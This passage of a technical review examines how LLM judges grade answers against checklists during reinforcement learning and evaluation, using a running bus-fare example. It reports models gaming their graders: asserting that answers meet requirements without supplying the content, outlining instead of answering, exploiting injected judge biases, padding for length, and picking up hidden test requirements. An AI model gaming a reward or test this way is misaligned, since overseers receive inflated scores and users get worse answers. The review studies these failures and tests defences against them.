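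Before the training, Mahmoud and colleagues had compared seven candidate judges with the panel's majority verdict on the untrained model's answers. The table gives each kind of error as a percentage of all verdicts:

| Judge | Medicine: false credit | Medicine: wrong rejection | Science: false credit | Science: wrong rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
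| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 7.7 | 1.4 | 8.4 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5 nano | 7.7 | 2.9 | 13.0 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.3 | 6.8 | 19.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1 | 1.0 | 31.0 | 1.5 |

All seven graders gave false credit more often than they wrongly rejected an item. The untrained model's answers met only about a third of the items, so an unmet item was more likely to be marked as met than these figures suggest. In science, GPT-4o mini probably credited more than a quarter of the unmet items.

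### Three kinds of false credit

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases of false credit from the four main training runs. GPT-5.4 described what the training judge had failed to enforce in each case, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three kinds.

| Kind | Share of cases | Bus-fare example |
|---|---|---|
| The answer meets only part of a compound item | 36.0% | Item 3 requires two closures from March to August. The answer mentions only that two routes closed in March. |
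| The judge treats unstated content as stated | 34.6% | Item 4 requires the conclusion that fares cannot have started the fall. The answer gives both dates but does not compare them. |
| The judge accepts related content as the required claim | 29.4% | Item 6 requires the answer to recognise that the sources do not allow an exact split. The answer remarks that many things affect ridership. |

In nearly all cases of the first kind, the judge accepted one required element and overlooked another. In about half the cases of the second kind, the judge inferred the claim from context, and in the rest, the claim lacked a required reason or qualification. In most cases of the third kind, the answer was on the right topic but did not make the specific claim.

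The weak judge gave false credit about seven times as often as the strong one, but the three kinds of mistake occurred in nearly the same proportions for both. These proportions also changed little between subjects or during training. The exact figures are less reliable than this general pattern, because a model sorted the mistakes and some fit more than one kind.

Frontier models make similar mistakes when they grade the work of AI agents. In one case from *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, an item required all the information in a report to date from 2019 to 2023. Gemini 3.1 Pro marked the item as met because the report gave that period as its scope, but it missed older evidence in the text. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 made the opposite mistake, rejecting an answer that described a safeguard because the answer did not explicitly call the safeguard necessary.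 Telling a judge to be more literal could therefore prevent some false credit but cause wrong rejections.

Inference items are open to all three kinds of false credit. Item 5 requires an answer to argue that ridership recovered while fares stayed up, which points to the closures. A judge could wrongly credit any of these sentences:

| Sentence in the answer | Why it fails item 5 | Kind of false credit |
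|---|---|---|
| "The closures were to blame, because ridership recovered in September." | It leaves out that fares stayed up. | Compound item partly met |
| "Ridership recovered in September, although fares stayed up." | It draws no conclusion. | Unstated content treated as stated |
| "Ridership recovered while fares stayed up, so passengers had got used to paying more." | It draws a different conclusion. | Related content accepted |

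The third mistake is the worst for the bus company, because the sentence fits an answer that blames the fares. The second may be the hardest to prevent, because a judge that knows the expected conclusion can easily read it into the answer. Mahmoud and colleagues don't report separate error rates for inference items, so it is unknown how much more often these items are wrongly marked as met.

### Answers that claim to meet the requirements

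A trained model can also gain marks by asserting that its answer is good. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) first trained a small model to imitate answers from a larger one that had seen the checklists and been told to maximise its score. They then trained the small model by reinforcement learning on science questions, with Qwen3-32B as the judge. After 600 steps, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of its answers for statements that they were correct or met the requirements. One answer received full marks for a derivation that it described but did not contain. A differently trained model wrote out formulas for the same question and scored 0.648.

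The same judge then marked the flagged answers again, with instructions to quote supporting text and to give no credit for such claims alone. The average score across all answers, flagged or not, fell from 0.830 to 0.404. This suggests that about half of the original score was false credit, although the study has no human marks to confirm it.

Wang, Shi and colleagues think that the small model picked up the habit from the larger model's answers, which may have included such claims alongside real content, and that reinforcement learning then strengthened it because the judge rewarded it. They also trained a model that, in the first stage, wrote its own answers and learned to match the larger model's probabilities for each next word. After reinforcement learning, the search flagged only 1.7% of this model's answers, and marking them again lowered its average score from 0.894 to 0.889.

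In another run, the larger model was not told to maximise its score. Changing the examples in this way removed the earlier exploit, but the small model that imitated the larger one learned to outline what an answer should contain instead of answering, and the judge still gave credit for the missing content. Regrading the flagged answers lowered the small model's average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

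False credit can also remove the score differences that the training program uses to compare answers. By step 600 of the first run, 41.2% of the questions had full marks on all eight answers.

### CHERRL: adding a known bias to the judge

In ordinary training, it is hard to tell which of a judge's weaknesses a model is exploiting, or when it started. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test bed called CHERRL, in which they add the weakness themselves. One judge marks each answer normally. A second judge looks for one irrelevant feature and adds a bonus if it is there:

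> training score = normal score + 0.5*b*

Here *b* is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The four features are particular words, a particular layout, good wishes to the reader, and praise for the answer itself. Because the two parts of the score are separate, the team can see when the model starts earning the bonus without writing better answers.

They trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two sets of tasks, instruction following and HealthBench. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. On HealthBench, it began to do so at about step 68 for good wishes, step 91 for particular words and step 460 for self-praise. Exploitation tended to start sooner when the feature had appeared more often in good answers than in poor ones early in training, but six runs are too few to establish a rule.

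In the other two runs, the model did not exploit the bonus. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that it rarely produced the rewarded feature by chance, so training had little opportunity to reinforce it. A judge's weakness may therefore do no harm for a long time, then matter a great deal once a model starts to exploit it. After the self-praise run, the model scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after the same training without the bonus.

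The team also built an agent that looks for exploitation in training logs, without access to the separate scores. Its best version found where exploitation began in all six runs, with an average error of 20 steps. Two simpler monitors that examined each step in isolation each missed three of the six.

CHERRL's normal score still comes from a judge model. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) used a program that could check every answer exactly, so the researchers knew the true scores throughout training. In every repetition, a model trained with a deliberately lenient checker ended up with a lower true score than one trained with the exact checker, and the difference was statistically significant in most repetitions. This is good evidence that lenient marking harms training, and that the declines in the other studies do not come only from disagreements between judges.

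### Splitting compound items

Splitting compound items can help prevent the first kind of false credit. The writing guidelines in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* include splitting most items that contain "and". For the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), a language model flags items that seem compound, and an expert decides whether to keep, reword, split, merge or delete each one. Checklists usually need two or three rounds of this review.

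Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, measured how splitting checklist items changes scores on HealthBench Professional, a set of clinicians' conversations with checklists written by physicians. They split each item that asked for "all of the following" or "at least one of the following" into separate items, divided its points equally among them, and had the same judge mark the same answers again. On conversations with an "all of" item, splitting raised scores by 18.9 points, because answers could now earn partial credit. On those with an "at least one of" item, it lowered scores by 8 to 16 points, because meeting one part no longer earned full credit. Splitting did not change the ranking of the six models they compared.

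False credit was not measured directly, but splitting the "all of" items raised scores. If the judge had often given full credit for half-met items, splitting would have lowered those answers' scores. On these items, the judge was therefore probably withholding credit for incomplete answers much more often than it was giving false credit. None of these models had trained against the checklists, however, and training could change that balance.

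Other evidence on splitting is mixed. *Prosa* (Malaquias, 2026) describes an earlier method that made judges more accurate and training scores more stable by splitting broad items and removing overlapping ones. But in *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), splitting general criteria and rewriting unclear ones increased agreement among judge models but not between the models and people.

Splitting would work for item 3 of the bus checklist, because the closures and their two dates are separate facts, but not for item 5, which has to keep the evidence and the conclusion together.

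### Requiring quotations

Another remedy is to make the judge quote the words that meet an item. Wang, Shi and colleagues marked their flagged answers again with new instructions that asked for quotations and warned the judge about empty claims. The judge's new verdicts lowered the average score from 0.830 to 0.422. The team then withdrew credit if the quoted text was missing from the answer, was only a heading, or merely asked for an answer, which lowered the average to 0.404. Because the team introduced the request for quotations and the warning together, the experiment can't show which of them made the judge stricter.

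A quotation can be genuine and still not support the verdict. For item 4, a judge could quote the sentences that give the two dates and then draw a conclusion that the answer doesn't state. The evaluator should ask the judge to quote the sentence that states the conclusion, and the item should fail if there isn't one.

Nagl proposes a similar check for law exams, in which software checks whether the judge's quotations appear in the answer. If a quotation doesn't appear, the system records this as its own error and takes no marks off the student. This seems fair, because the student isn't responsible for the judge's misquotation, but Nagl gives no measurements of how well the design works.

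### Stronger judges and earlier stopping

A stronger training judge is the remedy with the clearest measured effect. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, it reduced false credit to about a seventh. Developers often choose weak judges because training needs so many verdicts and a stronger judge costs more per verdict.

They can also stop training before the answers get worse. The training judge's own score is a poor guide to when this happens, because it keeps rising. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no judge at all. The model writes answers with the checklist in view, and the team calculates how probable the model finds those answers with and without it:

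> gap = average of [log *p*(answer, given the question) − log *p*(answer, given the question and the checklist)]

The team divides each logarithm by the length of the answer. The gap is normally negative and moves towards zero as the model learns to write what the checklist requires without seeing it. With the weak judge, the gap came closest to zero partway through training and then levelled off or widened. In all four main runs, it was closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, so it could help a developer decide when to stop training.

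### Rubric Dropout

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, make the checklist itself harder to exploit. At each training step, they randomly omit some of a question's items from scoring, usually 30% to 50%. They score all answers to a question at that step on the same reduced checklist, so the scores remain comparable, and they always use the full checklist in tests.

Leaving out checklist items at random is meant to make it risky for a model to rely on one easy item. If each item independently has an even chance of being left out, an answer that leads another only because of false credit on one item loses its lead half the time. A lead that comes from three items of equal weight disappears completely only one time in eight.

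Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost 20 times as much, both marked answers to questions from other benchmarks. The table gives averages for the largest model late in training (steps 400 to 600). False credit is the percentage of items that GPT-4o mini accepted and Sonnet rejected.

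| | Medicine: Sonnet's score | Medicine: false credit | Science: Sonnet's score | Science: false credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full checklist | 28.2% | 40.4% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| About 30% of items left out | 29.2% | 38.9% | 56.8% | 29.8% |
| About 50% of items left out | 30.1% | 37.2% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

The gain is modest in medicine and larger in science, but a lot of false credit remains in both. The best share of items to leave out varied with model size and subject. For the smallest model in medicine, leaving out half the items brought no gain, and for the largest, leaving out 60% made the results slightly worse than using the full checklist. Nearly every condition had only one training run.

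Much of dropout's benefit comes from slowing a decline in scores. In science, the largest model's best score at any point in training was 67.5% with the full checklist and 69.8% with half the items left out. Both are well above the late averages in the table, so stopping at the right time would have helped more than dropout did. But finding that time required an expensive second judge. Dropout needs no extra judge calls, and a developer could combine it with earlier stopping.

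Near-duplicate items weaken the method. If three items reward the same thing and each has an even chance of being left out, all three are missing only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried grouping items with similar wording and leaving out whole groups. This raised Sonnet's late scores by 0.8 to 2.8 points more than leaving out items independently did.

Their results also suggest which items are most prone to false credit. At step 600, leaving out half the items had raised the share of science items about comparisons that Sonnet accepted from 41.9% to 55.9%, but the share for items that asked for examples only from 59.5% to 63.4%. Comparisons are closer to the inference items on the bus checklist, but this evidence is indirect because many comparison items could ask only for a stated fact.

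### Cheap judges in exams and in training

This seems to conflict with Lin's finding that cheap judge models mark exam answers much as expensive ones do. One difference is that nobody had trained the models in that study to score well with those judges. Training favors answers that the judge scores highly, including those it scores too highly, so a judge accurate enough to mark an exam may not be accurate enough to use in training.

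Lin also had no human marks to compare the judges with, so the study would not have revealed leniency shared by all the judges. Cheap judges can perform well. GPT-OSS-20B agreed with Mahmoud and colleagues' panel on more than 90% of items, almost as often as the much larger GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-4o mini, the weak judge in these experiments, dates from 2024, and today's cheap models may do much better.

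A judge's accuracy on fixed answers doesn't fully determine how useful it is for training. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B mark each item either as true or false or on a scale from 0 to 10. The 0-to-10 ratings agreed less often than the true-or-false marks with the majority of three stronger models, but training with them produced the better model in seven of eight comparisons. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to the finer ratings producing fewer ties between answers.

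The training experiments covered medicine, science, following instructions and tasks that a program could check, but none used multi-passage questions with a source set. False credit might grow faster on these questions because their checklists depend more on inference items, or it might grow more slowly if the judge can check answers against the sources.

Evaluators should find out, if possible, which judge a tested model was trained with, even if they never train models themselves. When Yang and colleagues trained their largest model on medical questions with the full checklist, the score GPT-4o mini gave its answers on the separate medical benchmark rose to 72%, while the score Sonnet gave them never went above 31.2%. A benchmark that used GPT-4o mini as its judge would have shown steady progress long after the answers started getting worse.

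## Checklists that reward coverage and miss faults

Even a judge that marks every item correctly can give full marks to a poor answer. Suppose a model answers the bus question like this:

> No. Ridership began to fall in March and fares rose only in June, so the fare rise cannot have started the fall. Two routes stayed closed from March to August, and ridership recovered in September while fares stayed up, which points to the closures. The sources do not show exactly how much of the fall each caused. The closures cost the company about £1.2 million, and 63% of passengers on those routes switched to cars. Towns that close routes usually lose a fifth of their passengers. The company should freeze fares, add evening buses and survey its customers.

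The answer meets items 1 to 6 and doesn't blame fares, so it scores 10 out of 10 and passes the strict test. But the model made up all three figures and gave advice that nobody requested. A shorter answer with the same opening and no mention of an exact split would score 9 out of 10 and fail the strict test, although the bus company could rely on all of it.

Items 1 to 6 are presence items, which reward an answer for containing something, and item 7 is an absence item, which checks that the answer doesn't contain a fault. Presence items are easier to write because the reference answer supplies a short list of things to include but no list of faults. For example, the checklist writer could forbid any figure for lost revenue, but would first have to guess that a model might invent one.

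### Higher checklist scores, worse answers

When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small model with a strong judge, false credit stayed fairly low. To test whether the answers had become better overall, they had their panel of frontier models compare the trained model's answers to 500 medical questions with the original model's. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the checklists, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. Excluding ties, they picked the same winner with both methods on only 27.8% of questions.

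The judges without a checklist also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

These judges are models too, and people might rate the answers differently. Part of the result also follows from the judges' instructions, which were to rate a long answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. The correctness scale counted errors, so an answer three times as long with the same share of wrong claims would get a lower rating. The trained model's answers were nearly three times as long (5,778 characters on average, up from 2,086). Length may explain much of the result, because answers that met more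 presence items contained more wrong claims but not a larger share of them. The longer answer is still worse for a patient who acts on one of its wrong claims.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the checklists are part of the cause. They had a model classify 12,956 items and found that presence items carried 90.2% of the weight and absence items 8.6%, with the rest fitting neither class. During training, the weighted share of presence items that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for absence items fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was on safety disclaimers such as advice to see a doctor, which a model can add to almost any medical answer without any more medical knowledge.

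This link is only a correlation, because the team did not train another model on checklists with more absence items. Their follow-up on HealthBench doesn't settle the question either. Absence items carry 22.5% of the weight there, and the trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24, which Mahmoud and colleagues consider consistent with HealthBench's better balance. But the smaller fall more likely comes from the questions, because the model had trained on the same lopsided checklists as before and the judges who gave this rating saw no checklist.

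*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the same reversal in medicine with a different small model and a different training judge. Training raised the model's HealthBench score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score for what the paper calls appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The appropriateness score uses separate criteria that physicians had agreed on and that played no part in the training. Given the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, including one against burying the referral in text. The physicians' criteria are also a kind of checklist, so the problem seems to lie in what a checklist covers and how it adds up, rather than in using one.

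### When longer answers earn more

An answer that makes only the argument from dates could add a sentence about the closures and the September recovery, and would deserve the extra marks for items 3 and 5. It could also add a paragraph of padding that lists everything that affects ridership, from the weather to petrol prices, and a judge might find the closures in the list and give credit. An evaluator can distinguish useful additions from padding by deleting every sentence that isn't needed for an item the answer met, then checking whether a reader would miss anything.

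Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, had two models write concise, ordinary and detailed answers to 406 clinical questions. Scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.058 for every extra 1,000 characters. Asking for detail changes what an answer covers as well as its length, so the increase reflects real coverage as well as any reward for padding.

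The result seems to conflict with Lin's exam study, in which the model that wrote longer answers scored no higher. In that study, the longer answers came from one model's wordier style, not from a request for more detail. They averaged only about 520 characters, and no question had more than four criteria, so adding material could gain little. The best set of answers averaged 234 characters. Training on the exam checklists might also have changed the result.

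Padding may raise scores most when a model lacks relevant information. *Beyond Recall* (2026), a study of how well models predict a particular person's behaviour, found a correlation of 0.60 between answer length and score when the model had no information about the person. The model filled those answers with hedging and loosely related facts. Once it had the facts about the person, the correlation fell to almost zero. The judges used a graded scale, so the effect might differ with yes-or-no items. In *PerceptionRubrics* (2026), which uses checklists to grade image descriptions, length had no significant correlation with one model's scores and only a weak one (0.17) with another's.

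Some benchmarks now adjust scores for length. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives the formula used for HealthBench Professional:

> adjusted score = *s* − *c*(*ℓ* − 2,000)

Here *s* is the checklist score from 0 to 1, *ℓ* is the answer's length in characters, and *c* is 0.0000294. The report gives a larger value, 0.0000784, for HealthBench Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench. That value subtracts 7.8 points out of 100 for every extra 1,000 characters.

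Adjusting scores for length can reverse a ranking. On HealthBench Hard, KMed-31B has an adjusted score of 25.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol has 41.2. Their answers average about 4,100 and 1,700 characters, which implies unadjusted scores of roughly 42 and 39, so KMed-31B would have ranked higher without the adjustment. Zhao and colleagues also adjusted their scores for length, but the order of ten models stayed the same on one set of questions and nearly the same on the other.

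A length adjustment treats useful and useless text alike. The formula also adds points to short answers, so an empty answer that met no items and triggered no penalties would score 0.157 on HealthBench Hard. Developers can also tune their systems to the adjustment. *MDIA* (2026), a paper on a medical system made of several AI agents, looked for the answer lengths that scored best on HealthBench Professional and told the system to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters. The system's average answer shrank from 4,383 characters to 2,789. The paper chose this target partly to suit the scoring rule, though patients may well prefer the shorter answers.

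### Adding absence items

The most direct remedy is to list more faults. Some should carry more than a small deduction. Zhao and colleagues, for example, give an answer no points if it makes any listed error that endangers the patient. Of the 2,992 items for their questions based on real laboratory reports, 715 check for such errors, including altered test values and misused thresholds. If item 7 worked this way, an answer that listed every fact about the buses and then blamed fares would score zero.

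The ten models that Zhao and colleagues tested avoided about 95% of these errors, weighted by penalty. The team warns that the answers may still be unsafe, because the items cover only the errors that physicians listed.

A longer list of forbidden claims can work well when someone knows exactly what the evidence supports. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) has 169 tasks that cannot be completed as asked. Each comes with evidence and a list of claims that an answer may and may not make. On 45 tasks selected as a stress test, dishonest answers exploited at least 36% of the checklists written by each language model, but none of the 45 checklists that followed the lists of claims. The exact rates are unreliable, because changing only the checking procedure moved one model's rate from 33.3% to 75.6%. Still, the result is encouraging for items like item 6 on the bus checklist, where the fault is a confident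 answer to an unsettled question.

Writing such lists takes expert time, and judges can be poor at applying them. In MA-Bench, the judge reported serious errors far more often than military planners did. A broad item, such as "the answer gives no figure that the sources do not support", would catch all three invented figures in the bus answer, but only if the judge had the passages and the chart data. The judge could apply a narrow item about lost revenue without the sources, but that item would miss the other two figures.

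Removing weak items that only check whether something is present takes less work. *NoeVera* (2026), a study of AI agents, deleted six items after an audit found that they rewarded agents for using a tool rather than for using evidence correctly. A checklist for multi-passage questions could have the same flaw if an item gave credit to an answer that mentions Passage B without using its content.

### ProRubric: scoring related items together

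*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* puts most of the blame on adding up items separately, because a model can then make up for missing the main point by collecting easy marks. To test this before any training, its researchers edited the original model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the training score changed. The table compares the usual sum with their own method, ProRubric:

| Edit to the answer | Items summed | ProRubric |
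|---|---|---|
| Name something on the checklist without explaining it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −2.2 |

Rewording an answer without changing its meaning raised either score by about one point. Deleting the key advice therefore lowered the usual summed score by no more than random variation, and adding a medical term raised that score by more than the deletion lowered it.

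ProRubric sorts a checklist into two to five groups. A group earns its points only if the answer meets every item in it:

> score = total weight of fully met groups / total weight of all groups

The bus checklist could be divided into three groups: the order of events (items 1, 2 and 4, worth 5 points), the closures and the recovery (items 3 and 5, worth 4), and the limits of the evidence and the penalty for blaming fares (items 6 and 7, worth 4). An answer that gives the facts in items 1, 2, 3 and 6 but blames fares meets no group in full, so it scores 0. It would score 4/13, or 0.31, if each item counted separately and avoiding the fault earned credit.

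Grouping also changes which improvements pay. Suppose a model meets items 1 and 2 in 90% of its answers and item 4 in only 10%, independently of each other. For a small improvement on one item, the expected gain per unit of probability is:

| Item | Items summed | Items grouped |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (fares rose in June) | 1/13 = 0.08 | 5/13 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.03 |
| 4 (fares cannot have started the fall) | 3/13 = 0.23 | 5/13 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.31 |

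The date is worth less than before because the rest of its group usually fails, and the missing inference is worth more.

Each group also has a failure clause, which names a fault that cancels the group's points whatever else the answer contains. If the second group's clause covered invented effects of the closures, the long answer at the start of this section would drop from 13/13 to 9/13. The judge would again need the sources to apply the clause.

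The next table shows the medical results for the smaller of the two models tested, averaged over three training runs:

| Training score | HealthBench | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Items summed | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Items summed, answers 42% shorter | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same items grouped, wording unchanged | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 |

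Shortening the answers barely helped, so length alone does not explain the decline. Grouping the same items recovered about a third of the loss. The failure clauses added 2.3 points of appropriateness, which is within the variation between runs, so this experiment gives only weak support for absence items. ProRubric still left the model well below its starting point, and its answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training. Points still add up across groups, so extra material still raises the score.

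The method needs a language model to group and rewrite the items once per question. The paper does not measure what the judging costs. A single verdict for each group also hides which item failed, and one wrong rejection can lose all the group's points. ProRubric did slightly worse than the usual sum on ResearchQA, whose questions reward broad coverage of the literature. The same could happen on multi-passage questions that ask for a survey of the evidence rather than a decision.

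### RubricArmor: testing a checklist against bad answers

An evaluator can also look for missing items by trying to cheat. In *Rubric Armor* (2026), Yang, Zhang and colleagues have a language model write an answer that should pass every item and still fail the task. The method, RubricArmor, then works as follows:

1. A judge marks the answer with the current checklist. The attack continues only if every item passes.
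2. A second judge checks that the answer really has the claimed fault and that the fault does serious damage.
3. Another model revises the checklist so that it catches the fault.
4. The first judge marks the bad answer again. The team keeps the revision only if the answer now fails an item and a reviewing model finds that the other valid items are intact.

These steps repeat for up to seven rounds, or until three rounds in a row produce no change. In one of the team's examples, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The first checklist tested only the name, and the revised one also tests the location. On the bus question, an attacker could submit the long answer with invented figures, and the repair would be to add a checklist item that penalizes invented figures.

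Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the checklists on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. Checklists written in a single step gave the better answer the higher score 70.1% of the time, counting ties as half. The figure was 74.0% for the best earlier method and 77.1% for RubricArmor. The checklists hardly grew (from an average of 4.4 items to 4.7 on one test set), so most of the improvement came from better items rather than more of them.

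When the attacker only described possible faults, without writing out a bad answer, and nobody confirmed the faults, accuracy fell to 71.7%. On one set of chat questions, it was lower than with no repair. The team thinks such repairs can penalise valid answers.

Training with the repaired checklists also gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, including every one that controlled for length or style. All three models improved at communication on HealthBench Hard, although their training used no medical checklists.

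The method's main drawback is that it needs several model calls per round for every question, although it stopped early on more than half of them. It also depends on the second judge, because if that judge mistakes a sound argument for a fault, the repair will make the checklist reject the argument. The attacker and the judges in these tests worked from the question without a separate source set. On multi-passage questions, they would need the sources to recognise an invented figure.

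### Adding an overall judgment

Another safeguard, suggested by Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison, is to have a judge also rate each answer without the checklist, then look for disagreements between the two scores. An answer with a high checklist score and a poor overall rating probably has a fault that no item covers. The rating takes at least one extra call per answer, and more if the judge compares two answers in both orders to cancel any preference for the answer shown first. People then have to read the disputed cases. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, the trained model did better on the checklist and the original did better in the overall judgment on 304 of the 432 questions without ties, so an evaluator could check only a sample.

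The overall judge can also be wrong. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judge models compared answers from before and after ordinary checklist training, without seeing a checklist. The table shows how often each preferred the original model:

| Subject | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

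In science, which model looked better depended almost entirely on the judge. In writing, both judges preferred the trained model, so checklist training doesn't always make answers worse.

A compromise is to show the judge the whole checklist but ask for one overall score. In training, this method matched ProRubric in medicine and came close to it in dialogue, without grouping the items. In science, it recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric. The single score also doesn't show which item an answer lost marks on.

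### Published checklists and contamination

Publishing a checklist lets others check and dispute its items, but developers, and possibly their models, also learn what earns marks. In a side experiment, Mahmoud and colleagues gave the original small model the checklist along with each medical question. Its score from the panel rose from 0.25 to 0.75, higher than it ever reached when trained with the weak judge and tested without the checklist. On science questions, the score rose from 0.30 to 0.65. About half the weight in the medical checklists was on items that state a specific fact, so giving a model the checklist gives it much of the answer. The same is true of the bus checklist.

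A developer can also raise a model's test score by training on similar checklists, without using any test questions. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *InfiMed-ORBIT*, wrote checklists for about 2,000 medical conversations, using part of HealthBench for examples. They excluded HealthBench Hard and filtered out similar material. Training on these checklists raised a small model's score on HealthBench Hard from 7.0 to 27.5. Its completeness score rose from 0.8 to 38.1, while its communication score fell from 57.5 to 45.3.

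Some of the gain looks real. The model became much better at asking for missing information, for example. But it had also learned from checklists modelled on the benchmark's own, though this isn't contamination in the usual sense, and the fall in communication resembles what Mahmoud and colleagues found. A score on a familiar style of checklist may therefore overstate how much the answers have improved for a patient.

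There is direct evidence that test material leaks into training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four base models (models before any training as assistants) a few solved examples and a test question, and let them keep writing after they had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to reproduce other test questions and their answers word for word, including 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 85.4% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. With no credit for leaked questions, its average over 20 benchmarks dropped from 85.2 to 68.6, and it went from first of the four models to last.

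Another of the paper's experiments is closer to checklist grading, because it uses AI agent tasks with hidden tests whose requirements work much like checklist items. One task asks for a harmony in the style of Bach without giving the range of notes for each voice. When the researchers had Kimi K3.1 Pro list its instructions, it included all four ranges from the hidden tests. While solving tasks normally, it stated apparent hidden requirements on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3. A model judge counted these, so the exact numbers may be off.

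These tests covered multiple-choice, short-answer, mathematics, programming and agent benchmarks, none of which used written checklists for grading. The tests show that models can learn hidden grading rules, but not how often this has happened with checklist benchmarks.

Agents that search the web can also find the answers during the test, even if the answers never leaked into their training data. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) defines this as a search that returns pages revealing the answers, where the pages come from the test set or closely overlap with it. It adds that reaching a benchmark's online repository doesn't prove an agent saw the answers, because the questions and the key may be stored separately. An evaluator would need to save the pages the agent opened and check them for checklist items or reference answers.

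Evaluators can publish a sample of their checklists and keep the rest private, though outsiders then can't check most of the items. They can also change the sources. If they move the fare rise in Passage A to February, before ridership fell, a model that still writes "June" has probably memorized the published version. In a similar test, Kimi K3.1 kept following a hidden rule after researchers had edited the task to contradict it. Each altered question needs a new reference answer and checklist, because a February fare rise would make items 2 and 4 wrong.
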